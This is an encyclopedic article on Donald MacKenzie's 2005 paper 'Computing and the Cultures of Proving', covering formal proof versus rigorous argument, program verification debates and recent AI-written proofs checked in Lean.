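# Donald MacKenzie's "Computing and the cultures of proving" (2005)

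## The paper, its occasion and the question it asks

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie published "Computing and the Cultures of Proving", a paper on mathematical proof and the computer, in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* in October 2005. A mathematical proof is an argument that settles a statement for every case the statement covers. Until the 1950s, people wrote all proofs and other people checked them. Since then, mathematicians have used computers for parts of proofs too long to do by hand, and computer scientists have written programs that find or check whole proofs. Some engineers and governments also want proofs about computers themselves, because lives and national security depend on programs and chips that can fail. Throughout his work on this subject, MacKenzie asks how people come to trust such proofs, and why an argument that convinces one group of specialists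 can fail to convince another.

MacKenzie took a first degree in applied mathematics at Edinburgh before turning to sociology, and he has held a chair there since 1992, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2026). He has also written about nuclear missile guidance and the mathematical models that financial traders use.

The 2005 paper followed MacKenzie's book *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), a history of computing, risk and proof over half a century. Penguin Random House's summary of the book mentions extensive interviews with participants. The book won the American Sociological Association's Robert K. Merton Award in 2003.

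### The Royal Society meeting

The paper came out of a two-day discussion meeting on the nature of mathematical proof that the Royal Society held in London in October 2004. MacKenzie organised the meeting with the geometer Michael Atiyah, the logician Angus Macintyre and Alan Bundy, a computer scientist who works on automated reasoning. He and Bundy had already shared a research grant for "Studies in the Sociology of Proof" from 1993 to 1995. According to the announcement, The Lecture List's *The nature of mathematical proof (discussion meeting)* (2004), the meeting would contrast experimental mathematics with rigour, automated proofs with human ones, and formal arguments with rigorous ones. The announcement also raised the question of what part proof plays in the way mathematicians learn and think.

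*The Nature of Mathematical Proof* (Bundy, Atiyah and colleagues, 2005), the organisers' abstract for the journal, describes the dispute behind the meeting. Some people hold that proof is a social process in which mathematicians convince one another. A computer cannot take part in that process, and people find its output hard to understand, so on this view what it does is not really mathematics. Many mathematicians had refused to accept the proofs of the four-colour theorem and of the Kepler conjecture (about the densest way to pack equal spheres), because both rely on a computer to work through cases that nobody can follow by hand. Computer scientists who prove things about programs draw the opposite conclusion. Their proofs are so long, and people so prone to slips, that only a complete check by machine gives the confidence a safety-critical system needs. Both camps accept that human readers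 cannot reliably check these proofs, but they disagree about whether that is a reason to reject the proofs or to have machines check them.

Two months after the meeting, the mathematician E. B. Davies reported that it had produced "a variety of insights" but no solutions, and that the mathematicians and computer scientists there had serious trouble communicating. This is one participant's impression, though Davies (2004), in *Whither Mathematics?*, supports it with an example. People at the meeting argued over whether formal proofs that programs are correct could have helped the referees of the Kepler proof. It turned out that no referee on the panel had understood the technique, so the panel had never considered it.

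MacKenzie's paper fills pages 2335 to 2347 of the journal issue that followed (volume 363, number 1835), with three pages of discussion after it. The quarrel did not split the contributors neatly by profession. In the same issue, Bundy, Jamnik and Fugard (2005), in *What is a proof?*, asked how human provers could accept a faulty proof of Euler's theorem on polyhedra for years when people already knew of counterexamples. They proposed that people reason with what they call schematic proofs, and that this explains why errors persist.

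### MacKenzie's argument

MacKenzie had used the phrase "cultures of proving" with audiences before the meeting. In the abstract of a talk at Princeton in October 2003, he suggested that proving by computer had produced cultures of proving different from those of ordinary mathematics. He promised to examine clashes between the two and tensions within automated proving, including a case where national security priorities had shaped how a proving program was built. In the announcement of a talk in Edinburgh, *A sociologist amongst the theorem provers* (MacKenzie, 2004), he tied each culture to the form of proof its members pursue.

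MacKenzie gives the reasoning in a companion chapter, *Computers and the Sociology of Mathematical Proof*, which began as a talk in 1998, came out in print in 2004 and reappeared in an anthology in 2006. He argues that our culture contains two ideals of proof: rigorous argument, which mathematicians accept because they follow its meaning, and formal proof, whose steps a machine can check without regard to meaning. Logicians had the idea of formal proof well before there were computers, but they used it to study mathematics, and hardly anyone wrote such proofs. Automation made them practical, which gave mathematicians a choice they had not had to face before.

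MacKenzie reaches this thesis through computer engineering. He begins with why people want proofs about computers and why they make them by machine, and gives evidence that standards of proof vary. He then turns to the two ideals, the disciplines that give each its authority, and the disagreements among people who have all settled on formal proof. They still have to choose a logic, for instance, and decide how far to trust the program that checks the proofs. MacKenzie is not arguing against proving things about computers. He notes that even then the effort had found errors that conventional methods had missed.

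### Why a sociologist studies proof

Karl Mannheim, who founded the sociology of knowledge, left mathematics and logic out of it. MacKenzie remarks on this exclusion in *Mechanizing Proof*, according to Hamilton's annotated list of works the book cites, *Unrefined Sources and Materials on Trustworthy Computing* (2002). The exclusion has an obvious rationale. Upbringing or interest might explain why people hold a political doctrine, but the truth of "two and two make four" seems enough to explain why people believe it.

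David Bloor, a colleague of MacKenzie's at Edinburgh, rejected that reasoning in the 1970s. Under what he named the "strong programme", sociologists should explain accepted and rejected beliefs, including mathematical ones, by the same kinds of cause. If mathematicians accept one purported proof and reject another, Bloor would have the sociologist ask the same questions in both cases: how the mathematicians had learned to recognise a proof, whom they trusted and what they had at stake. The usual account instead says that they accepted a good proof because it was valid, and looks for a prejudice or a blunder only when they made a mistake.

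The rule concerns how to explain belief, and it is compatible with the accepted proof being perfectly valid, which is one reply to the objection that it gives truth no role. According to Hamilton's notes, MacKenzie draws on Bloor for the idea of a "zero-sum" contest, in which anything society contributes to knowledge reduces the contribution of reality, and denies that his own work has that effect. The rule cannot show that any particular theorem owes its acceptance to social causes. That requires case studies, and there were few for mathematics. MacKenzie observes in the chapter that nearly all the empirical work after Bloor dealt with the natural sciences, and he describes the existing arguments for a sociology of proof as schematic at least.

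There was some precedent for disagreement about mathematical reasoning. Eighteenth-century mathematicians manipulated infinitely small quantities in ways that their nineteenth-century successors would not allow. In the early twentieth century, mathematicians fought over whether a proof about infinite sets may assume that every meaningful statement is either true or false. Computer arithmetic is a more recent example. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so their designers have to decide how to round, and they proposed different arithmetics. The closest to an agreed arithmetic is a standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. MacKenzie argues in *Negotiating Arithmetic, Constructing Proof* (1993) that its makers had to negotiate it because they could not derive it from timeless mathematical truths.

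Mathematicians also take a lot on trust. In *Some Random Thoughts Generated by Reading the Article of Donald Mackenzie*, the applied mathematician Philip J. Davis admits that he has never read a proof that π is transcendental (that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients), though he has used the fact in several places. Davis is only one mathematician, and he largely agrees with MacKenzie, but probably few mathematicians have checked everything they rely on.

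As computing brought mathematical proof into commerce and regulation, MacKenzie and his colleagues predicted in 1987 that a court might soon have to rule on what a proof is. A lawsuit over VIPER, a microprocessor developed for the British Ministry of Defence, came close to forcing such a ruling in 1991.

Eric Livingston had already used the phrase "Cultures of proving" as the title of a 1999 article in *Social Studies of Science*. Livingston is an ethnomethodologist, a sociologist who studies how people make what they are doing recognisable to one another as, say, a queue or a lecture. "Cultures of proving" argues that looking closely at the technical detail of proofs shows mathematics embedded in a surrounding culture of proving, and brings out what it is to be a member of that culture. Livingston is interested in what provers do that lets other provers see it as proving. MacKenzie uses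 the phrase to compare communities, particularly people who prove by machine and ordinary mathematicians. He knew the article, since Hamilton lists it among the references of *Mechanizing Proof*. The companion chapter cites an earlier book by Livingston, *The Ethnomethodological Foundations of Mathematics* (1986).

### Proofs about computers and proofs made with computers

"Computer proof" can mean a proof about a computer or a proof made with one. In the first kind, the theorem concerns a program or a chip. It might state, for example, that a railway signalling program never shows green to two trains on the same stretch of track. In the second kind, a computer does some of the proving, and the theorem may have nothing to do with computing, as with the four-colour theorem, which is about maps.

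MacKenzie finds proofs about computers in systems on which lives depend, systems on which national security depends, and key parts of some microprocessors. Proofs made with computers have more varied origins. Mathematicians wanted help with parts of very complicated arguments. Artificial intelligence researchers wanted to show that a machine could think, and Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theory Machine, usually considered the first artificial intelligence program, proved simple theorems of logic. Philosophers and logicians also wrote proving programs, and one of them, Hao Wang, seems to have regarded the artificial intelligence work as incompetent trespassing.

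People who prove things about computers nearly always use a computer to do it. The same dispute can therefore be about both whether the theorem describes the real machine and whether the program that proved it can be trusted.

### What testing leaves uncovered

One reason to want a proof about a computer system is that testing may not be able to rule out faults. The usual way to find out whether a program works is to run it on chosen inputs and check the results. This can reveal faults, but it can show that none remain only if the tests are exhaustive. Advocates of testing told MacKenzie emphatically that exhaustive testing is possible, while advocates of proof often denied it.

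Exhaustive testing could mean trying every possible input, which is normally hopeless. The valid inputs to a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the machine, are all the programs anyone could write in the language. A weaker meaning is that the tests take the program down every path it could follow, where a path is one complete sequence of the choices it makes as it runs. Even a program of ten to twenty lines can have about 10<sup>14</sup> paths, or 100 trillion, according to a standard textbook by Glenford Myers that MacKenzie cites. For example, if each pass through a loop offers five routes and the program makes twenty passes, there are 5<sup>20</sup> paths, roughly 95 trillion. At a million tests a second, 100 trillion paths would take more than three years.

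Even tests that cover every path can miss an error. For example, a program that should double a number but squares it by mistake has only one path, and testing it with the input 2 gives the correct answer, 4.

A proof covers all the inputs at once, just as a geometer proves a theorem for every triangle without drawing them all. If the program computes *x* + *x*, one line of algebra shows that the result is 2*x* for every *x*. The same attempt fails for the faulty program, since *x* × *x* equals 2*x* only when *x* is 0 or 2, and the failure exposes the fault.

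Formal verification means proving that a model of a program or hardware design agrees with its specification, which is an exact statement of what the system should do. Specifications are written in mathematical notation because English is too ambiguous. They can be far longer than the statement of any ordinary theorem, and Davies mentions that the one for the programming language Java may run to more than a hundred pages. Sometimes engineers derive the design from the specification step by step, but more often they write the program in the usual way and construct the proof afterwards.

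Most of the computer industry has never relied on proof. Commercial firms have to contain costs and ship products, and they have generally accepted testing, along with review by people who did not write the program, as the best practical method. Tested systems seem in practice to be more reliable than statistical analysis predicts. MacKenzie suggests this may be because programmers have a good sense of where mistakes are likely to be and aim their tests there. He adds that the evidence may make testing look better than it is, because the worst systems never come into wide use and users go on finding bugs in the ones that do. The argument that testing leaves some cases unchecked is therefore strongest where a single failure could kill someone or give away a secret, and governments, above all the American national security agencies, joined academic computer scientists in pursuing proof.

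The first people to verify programs, in the 1960s, used pencil and paper. They soon found the work too tedious and error-prone for anything beyond toy examples, and from the 1970s the field turned to software. This included proof checkers, which look for errors in a stored proof, and automated theorem provers, which search for a proof themselves. In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, a person or an AI system writes the proof and the program checks it. Proof assistants owe much of their design to the British computer scientist Robin Milner. Gordon (2015) judges in *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* that Milner's theory of tactics "revolutionized" their architecture. A tactic is a small procedure that breaks the statement to be proved into simpler ones, so the user can direct the proof in large steps while the machine fills in and checks the small ones.

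## Formal proof and rigorous argument

MacKenzie's two kinds of proof differ in the size of their steps, and also in what it takes to check them.

In the companion chapter, MacKenzie defines a formal proof as a finite sequence of formulae. Each formula must either be an axiom, which the system accepts without proof, or follow from earlier formulae by a stated rule of inference. The usual example of a rule is modus ponens, which derives *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*". A machine can check the proof because applying the rules doesn't require knowing what the formulae mean.

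A rigorous argument is an argument that mathematicians or other relevant specialists accept as a proof but that is not a formal proof in this sense. Euclid's geometry consists of rigorous arguments, and so do almost all articles in modern mathematics journals. Whether a sequence of formulae is a formal proof depends only on the sequence and the rules, but a rigorous argument needs specialists' acceptance and can lose it when someone finds a mistake.

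MacKenzie uses "rigorous argument" for what many writers would call "informal proof", because "informal" makes this kind of proof sound inferior to the formal kind, which is one of the points in dispute. He took the term from a 1991 British Ministry of Defence standard for safety-critical software. Specialists had no settled vocabulary. For example, many mathematicians would call a deduction from the axioms of set theory a formal proof, even if its steps were not simply applications of logical rules.

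### One theorem proved both ways

A rigorous argument that the sum of two even numbers is even takes one line. Any two even numbers have the form 2*a* and 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers, and 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), which is even.

A formal proof of the same fact takes twelve lines in the system used below. All letters stand for whole numbers. The arrow → means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ∃k means "there is a whole number k such that". Even(n) abbreviates ∃k (n = 2·k).

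| Line | Formula | Axiom or rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (m = 2·a ∧ n = 2·b) → m + n = 2·a + 2·b | Equality axiom: equals added to equals give equals |
| 2 | 2·a + 2·b = 2·(a + b) | Distributive law, an axiom of arithmetic |
| 3 | 2·a + 2·b = 2·(a + b) → (m + n = 2·a + 2·b → m + n = 2·(a + b)) | Equality axiom: things equal to the same thing are equal |
| 4 | m + n = 2·a + 2·b → m + n = 2·(a + b) | Modus ponens, lines 2 and 3 |
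| 5 | (m = 2·a ∧ n = 2·b) → m + n = 2·(a + b) | Chaining, lines 1 and 4: from p → q and q → r, infer p → r |
| 6 | m + n = 2·(a + b) → ∃k (m + n = 2·k) | Logical axiom: what holds of a particular number holds of some number |
| 7 | (m = 2·a ∧ n = 2·b) → ∃k (m + n = 2·k) | Chaining, lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | m = 2·a → (n = 2·b → ∃k (m + n = 2·k)) | Splitting a joint condition, line 7 |
| 9 | ∃k (m = 2·k) → (n = 2·b → ∃k (m + n = 2·k)) | Existence rule on a, line 8: allowed only if a does not occur after the main arrow |
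| 10 | n = 2·b → (∃k (m = 2·k) → ∃k (m + n = 2·k)) | Exchanging two conditions, line 9 |
| 11 | ∃k (n = 2·k) → (∃k (m = 2·k) → ∃k (m + n = 2·k)) | Existence rule on b, line 10: allowed only if b does not occur after the main arrow |
| 12 | Even(n) → (Even(m) → Even(m + n)) | Definition of Even, line 11 |

Some systems start from fewer axioms and have to prove the distributive law first, which would make the derivation longer.

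To check line 4, a program only has to confirm that line 3 consists of line 2, an arrow and a further formula, and that line 4 is that further formula. If someone replaced every 2 in the table with a 7, the program would still accept the proof, which would then be about multiples of seven although it still contained the word "Even".

Because the rules ignore meaning, applying them can expose a mistake that a reader's sense of the meaning might hide. Suppose a beginner calls both even numbers 2*a*. The algebra gives 4*a*, which is even, but this proves only the case where the two numbers are equal. A reader who already believes the theorem may not notice. In the formal version, line 8 would contain *n* = 2·*a*, the letter *a* would occur after the main arrow, and the program would reject line 9. MacKenzie thinks this protection matters most in verifying computer systems, where proofs are rarely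 deep but are long and intricate, and where people badly want the verification to succeed.

The one-line version has other advantages. A reader can survey it, that is, read it through and grasp it as a whole, and feel that the theorem must be true. The reader can also reuse the idea to show that the sum of two odd numbers is even, since (2*a* + 1) + (2*b* + 1) = 2(*a* + *b* + 1). A misprint does little harm. Most readers would correct 2(*a* + *c*) to 2(*a* + *b*) without thinking, whereas the same misprint in line 2 of the table would make the program stop. MacKenzie observes that misprints are common in published proofs and that readers are convinced by the overall structure, which is more than a collection of separate steps.

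### From Hilbert to the computer

In the 1920s Hilbert, the German mathematician behind the formal definition, wanted to study proof itself by mathematical means, and for that he needed a simple model of what a proof is. He did not expect mathematicians to write their own proofs formally. Bundy and colleagues give two purposes for formal logic: avoiding faulty proofs and proving things about proofs. Their example of the second is Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. They add that a proof was any convincing argument before formal logic, and still is.

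As late as 1957, the logician Peter Nidditch wrote that in all of mathematical literature "there is not a single valid proof in the logical sense". He meant that no published proof met the logicians' definition, not that the theorems were false. Mathematicians had probably not written such proofs because of their length. The derivation in the table above takes twelve lines to prove something a schoolchild can see, and a derivation of a research theorem would be far too long for anyone to write by hand.

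A computer can do this work by matching patterns in strings of symbols, which made formal proof practical. Few mathematicians took it up at first. MacKenzie mentions QED, a proposal for a giant computerised encyclopaedia of mechanically proved mathematics, which met with indifference.

### The authority of logic and of mathematics

MacKenzie (1996), in *Proof and the computer*, suggests that formal proof draws its authority from logic, while rigorous argument draws its authority from mathematics. The two disciplines overlap in subject but are to some extent socially separate. Logic developed closer to philosophy, and some university mathematics departments do not regard even mathematical logic as properly theirs. "I was going to be a mathematician, so I didn't learn any logic," one interviewee told him. Another had learned the logicians' definition of proof as an undergraduate and was already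 annoyed by how vague mathematicians were about it.

Defenders of formal proof can therefore cite logic to show that ordinary proofs have gaps, while their critics can point out that mathematicians have proved theorems for centuries without filling those gaps. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis made the critics' argument in their 1979 attack on program verification. Davis goes further in *Some Random Thoughts Generated by Reading the Article of Donald Mackenzie*, treating logic as one more mathematical specialty and denying that mathematics needs a foundation.

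MacKenzie does not claim that people's training determines which kind of proof they prefer. Many computer scientists have studied both mathematics and logic, and logicians themselves usually prove theorems about formal systems by rigorous argument. Anyone who wanted to automate proof, whatever their training, had little choice but to automate the formal kind. The software executive Martyn Thomas, who defended the VIPER proof by pointing out that most of mathematics would fail a strictly formal test, had trained as a biochemist.

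With those limits, the claim is hard to refute, since it is only about which discipline each side can appeal to. It still needs a qualification, because eminent mathematicians have endorsed formal proof as the standard for their own subject.

### Two ideals or one?

MacKenzie acknowledges a widely held view that a rigorous argument is a sketch of a formal proof. On this view, the contrast between the two ideals largely disappears. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, traces the view to the American mathematician Saunders Mac Lane and to Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who published under one name, and calls it almost an orthodoxy among mathematicians today. The reasoning is as follows.

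1. The ideal proof is a formal proof, with every inference made from the axioms by a stated rule.
2. Almost nobody writes such proofs, because they are unmanageably long.
3. An ordinary proof is therefore rigorous if it gives enough detail for a routine translation into a formal proof.
4. When mathematicians judge a proof rigorous in their usual way, such a translation is in fact possible.
5. So ordinary proofs and formal proofs answer to the same ideal and differ in how much they write down.

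Mac Lane's 1934 doctoral dissertation had partly spelled out what counts as "routine". He described twenty or more standard moves, such as "substitute the definitions" and "use one of the standard identities of algebra", and showed that many proofs could be shortened to a list of moves. The even-number proof shortens well to four moves: substituting the definition of "even", naming the two halves, using the distributive law and substituting the definition back, with the rest of the table being bookkeeping.

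It is much harder to show that such a translation exists for a long research proof that experts have accepted as rigorous. Bourbaki's evidence was that mathematicians who doubt a proof write it out in more and more detail, moving towards a formal text, until everyone is satisfied. But they normally stop far short of a formal text, so the habit shows that extra detail settles doubts, not that they are aiming at formal proof. Hamami concludes that the sketch view withstands criticism better than its opponents think, but that it depends on a particular account of how mathematicians judge rigour, and that evidence about their actual judgments could overturn this account.

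Jody Azzouni, a philosopher at Tufts University, defended a related view but later gave it up. In 2004 he proposed that an ordinary proof *indicates* a formal derivation, rather than abbreviating or sketching one. The proposal was meant to explain why mathematicians agree so readily about proofs that no machine could check as written. *Interpreting Naproche*, by Carl and Koepke, offers some support from software that turns simple proofs in ordinary language into derivations, though one would expect this to work on simple texts. Azzouni also reviewed MacKenzie's book *Mechanizing Proof* for *Philosophia Mathematica* (Bueno and Azzouni 2005).

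The agreement is remarkable, as Azzouni (2006) argues in *How and Why Mathematics Is Unique as a Social Practice*. He says that a social explanation of a custom should include evidence that people could do otherwise and identify pressures strong enough to stop them. Both are easy to find for food, dress or religion. Mathematics shows far less variety, and mathematicians do not need the threat of prison to conform. They also treat mistakes unusually. When they find an old error, they withdraw the result and whatever they built on it. In language, a repeated mistake can become the correct form. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland, but people mistakenly applied it to the island, which kept the name.

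Azzouni's explanation has several parts, including inborn abilities and the need for arithmetic and geometry to work when people apply them, but the part relevant to MacKenzie concerns logic. Azzouni argues that until the twentieth century, mathematicians all reasoned by roughly the same logic, the one that governs "and", "not", "if", "every" and "some", and that they did so before logicians had written it down. His evidence is that logicians later recast classical mathematics in systems using that logic alone. He dismisses the objection that mathematicians never consciously followed such rules, noting that people also speak grammatically without being able to state the grammar. If he is right, the logicians who defined formal proof made explicit much of what already kept mathematicians in agreement, rather than inventing a rival to rigorous argument.

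This is a serious challenge to the idea of separate cultures of proving, but it still leaves MacKenzie with a subject. Azzouni distinguishes disputes about concepts, after which mathematicians can eventually pool their results, from disputes about methods of proof, after which they may not be able to. The quarrel between Hilbert and the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer over proofs about infinite sets was about methods. Formal and rigorous proofs are closer than the two sides of that quarrel were, because a mathematician can use a theorem from a proof assistant in an ordinary paper as long as both rely on the same logic. But a judge nearly had to decide what "proof" meant in the VIPER lawsuit, and Azzouni's explanation of agreement among mathematicians does little to account for a contract dispute.

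Azzouni gave up his indicator view, that an ordinary proof indicates a formal derivation, in 2009. Larvor (2022), in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, explains that the main difficulty is that almost none of these derivations have been written. A derivation that does not exist cannot cause mathematicians to agree. Larvor grants that people might still be affected by their belief that one could be written, but that belief would then need explaining.

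Other critics deny that the translation is routine. The mathematician Yehuda Rav argued that proofs contain moves specific to their topic, which formal logic cannot reproduce without loss. Reuben Hersh held that formalising a theory changes its meaning. *Does Reason Evolve?* reports Hersh's complaint that the formal picture of proof is timeless, ahistorical and even "inhuman". One ordinary proof may also correspond to several quite different derivations, which makes it hard to say that any of them captures its structure.

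The best defence of the sketch view comes from the philosopher and logician Jeremy Avigad. He asks what the correctness of an ordinary proof could mean, if not that a formal derivation exists. He also describes how mathematicians keep long proofs reliable: they divide them into reusable parts, look for several routes to the same result, and write so that errors are easy to spot. Larvor replies that these methods make sense without formal derivations, so an opponent of the sketch view can accept all of them. He admits that the opponent still has to explain what correctness is. Tatton-Brown (2023), in *Rigour and Proof*, tries to do so by starting from how people learn to read and write valid proofs.

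Larvor and Avigad agree that a sound ordinary proof can in principle be formalised, and the growing number of formalised theorems supports them. So the sketch view may well be right that there is a single standard of correctness. But a formal proof can meet that standard without giving its readers any idea why the theorem is true, so MacKenzie can still say that people want two different things from a proof. *What is a proof? What should it be?* (2019) recommends supplying both an ordinary proof for people and a formal one for machines wherever possible.

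### Machines that write both kinds

MacKenzie described the link between formal proof and automation as close but not one-to-one. Programs could carry out some calculations within a rigorous argument, but none could handle the full range of arguments that mathematicians use, and he wrote that there were no "artificial mathematicians". In practice, people wrote rigorous arguments, while formal proof was done mostly by machines and the specialists who ran them.

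Many mathematicians have since taken up formal proof. Macbeth (2024), in *Algorithm and abstraction in formal mathematics*, describes libraries of formal mathematics that hundreds of people build together, reviewing one another's contributions and often reworking them a year later. They treat formal proofs as something for people to read, not just machines, and discuss whether a proof is beautiful or clever. Macbeth argues that they have developed their own taste, and that they use computation and abstraction differently from mathematicians who write in prose.

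AI systems now also write rigorous arguments. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids, the determinant still has both plus and minus signs, and the permanent has only plus signs. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant of an *n*-by-*n* grid grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Valiant conjectured that this is not true of the permanent.

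In the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives the bounds. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least exp(*c*(log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup>) operations, for some positive constant *c* and large enough *n*. OpenAI's proof gives a bound of the same form, with the exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3. Since *n*<sup>*k*</sup> equals exp(*k* log *n*), both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of *n*.

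Each company published a paper for people to follow and a formal proof in Lean for a program to check. According to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026), an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the proof and wrote both the 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean, more than a thousand lines for each page. Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. OpenAI's Lean version runs to 440,000 lines, according to the Chinese news report *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026).

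Aaronson says that the Lean versions certify the result well beyond what a journal would normally require. He accepted the theorem while admitting that he understood only a little of the technique. The formal proofs gave him reason to believe the result before he understood the argument in the papers, which reverses the usual order for a mathematician reading a new result. Lean cannot settle whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper.

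A machine's prose does not automatically have the virtues that MacKenzie found in rigorous argument. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a Lean certificate. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reaction of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She said the paper was so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help". She had to ask an AI model to gather the properties of one central construction from claims scattered through the text.

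People can also explain an AI model's work themselves. On the day of the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Aaronson reports that they credited an AI model with all the main ideas. Before posting the method, they checked the model's work and then rewrote it to make it simpler and clearer.

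## How mathematicians decide to accept a proof

A rigorous argument leaves out most of its logical steps, so nobody can check it just by applying fixed rules to the written text. Specialists have to judge whether a competent reader could fill the gaps. For example, a proof about two different whole numbers might begin by assuming "without loss of generality" that the first is the smaller. This is a mistake unless the two numbers play the same role in the theorem.

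Mathematicians rarely decide alone or all at once whether to accept a proof. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) describes a series of steps at which someone may notice a mistake. A mathematician first explains the idea to colleagues at a blackboard, and reconsiders it if they are not convinced. If they find it believable, the mathematician circulates a draft and then submits a paper to a journal, whose editors send it to referees. After publication, readers restate the result in their own terms, generalise it and use it in their own proofs.

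On this account, refereeing is an early filter. De Millo and colleagues cite an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, most of which other mathematicians ignore. Even when experts examine proofs closely, they may have to go by the balance of evidence. An American and a Japanese group of topologists once announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then reached the American answer by a different proof, and the Japanese group went back to think about it.

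Mathematicians disagree about how well they check proofs. The geometer William Thurston wrote that they have good human processes for checking validity, but he also thought that getting a computer program to run at all takes far more exactness than mathematicians expect of a proof. *A Replication Crisis in Mathematics?* disputes his first claim and argues that programs certified by formal methods meet a higher standard still. The number theorist Andrew Granville points to flawed proofs that mathematicians repaired because the overall plan was robust.

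In *Some Random Thoughts Generated by Reading the Article of Donald Mackenzie*, the applied mathematician Philip J. Davis treats proof as one of several kinds of mathematical evidence and regards proofs as probabilities, though often very high ones. To show how mathematicians validate a proof in practice, he quotes the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules for its million-dollar prizes. The solver must publish in a refereed journal and wait two years. If mathematicians still generally accept the solution, the institute appoints a committee to verify it. Davis thinks these rules nearly imply that mathematics is a social construction. That conclusion seems too strong, since the wait makes sense only if real mistakes tend to come to light within two years.

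Davis does not name the article he is answering. He evidently learned from it about the VIPER case, the British legal dispute over proof, but MacKenzie wrote about that case in several places, so Davis's remarks may not concern the 2005 paper.

### How a faulty proof of Euler's theorem survived

Euler's theorem states that for any polyhedron (a solid with flat faces), the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. For example, a cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy argued for the theorem as follows.

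1. Remove one face and stretch the others out flat. There is now one face fewer, so it is enough to show that the total is 1.
2. Draw diagonals to cut the remaining faces into triangles. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which leaves the total unchanged.
3. Remove the triangles one by one. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face. The total is again unchanged.
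4. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

Many people found Cauchy's proof convincing, but the theorem fails for a cube with a cube-shaped hole inside it. This solid has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so the sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The proof's first step fails because the solid has two separate surfaces. Removing a face from the outer surface leaves the inner one closed, and a closed surface can't be stretched flat.

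Bundy and colleagues explain the error by treating Cauchy's argument as a recipe, which they call a schematic proof. The recipe is supposed to produce a proof for each particular polyhedron. A complete proof would also show that the recipe always works, which Cauchy did not do. Someone who tries it on a few familiar solids will find that it works, and may not meet an exception for years. Even then, it can be hard to tell which step failed. Bundy and colleagues describe two programs that construct schematic proofs about whole numbers. Both include the check that Cauchy omitted, so they produce only correct proofs.

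Their evidence that people reason this way comes from theorems that are easy to see but hard to prove. Repeatedly moving the first item of the list *a*, *b*, *c* to the back gives *b*, *c*, *a*, then *c*, *a*, *b*, then *a*, *b*, *c* again. Most people readily agree that a list of any length returns to its original order after as many moves as it has items. The standard method of proof is induction, which means proving the claim for the empty list and then showing that if it holds for one list, it also holds for a list one item longer. But a direct induction fails here. One way to fix the proof is to prove a more general statement first, but people find that statement harder to judge than the original. They probably judged the original in another way, such as by running through a typical list in their heads.

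In 2005 this was a hypothesis, with informal support from human subjects and experiments still to come. It is better at explaining why people believed Cauchy's proof than why they kept believing it after they knew of the hollow cube. Some of them denied that the hollow cube was a polyhedron. They could do this because nobody had fixed the definition, which a formal proof would have required them to do first.

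Bundy and colleagues, writing in the same journal issue, say that schematic proof fills a gap in MacKenzie's classification of proofs. Schematic proof is a kind of rigorous argument that a machine can carry out, so an automated proof need not be a formal one.

### The 1979 argument against program verification

De Millo and colleagues described the social life of proofs to attack program verification. They argue that mathematicians often make mistakes and other mathematicians correct them, but that a verification gets no such scrutiny because nobody wants to read it. Even a small program can require dozens of pages of tedious substitutions with no interesting ideas, so nobody will sketch its verification on a napkin for a friend or borrow a method from it. Programmers must therefore believe a verification blindly or not at all, and the three conclude that program verification "is bound to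 fail".

De Millo and colleagues anticipate the reply that a machine could do the checking. Suppose a programmer feeds in a 300-line program and comes back to find 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer cannot follow the proof and can only trust the machine. Even if the verdict were trustworthy, the programmer would not know how the program behaves in conditions its specification does not cover. De Millo and colleagues also fear that designers who expect a program to be perfect will leave out safeguards, making any failure worse.

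Two of their arguments do not depend on anyone reading the proof. First, people's requirements start out informal, so no formal proof can show that a specification captures them. Real specifications are also full of special cases. The French national railway's payroll, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates. Second, programmers constantly alter working software, and a one-line change can wreck a large system. After a change, the old verification guarantees nothing about the new version, which may take just as much work to verify.

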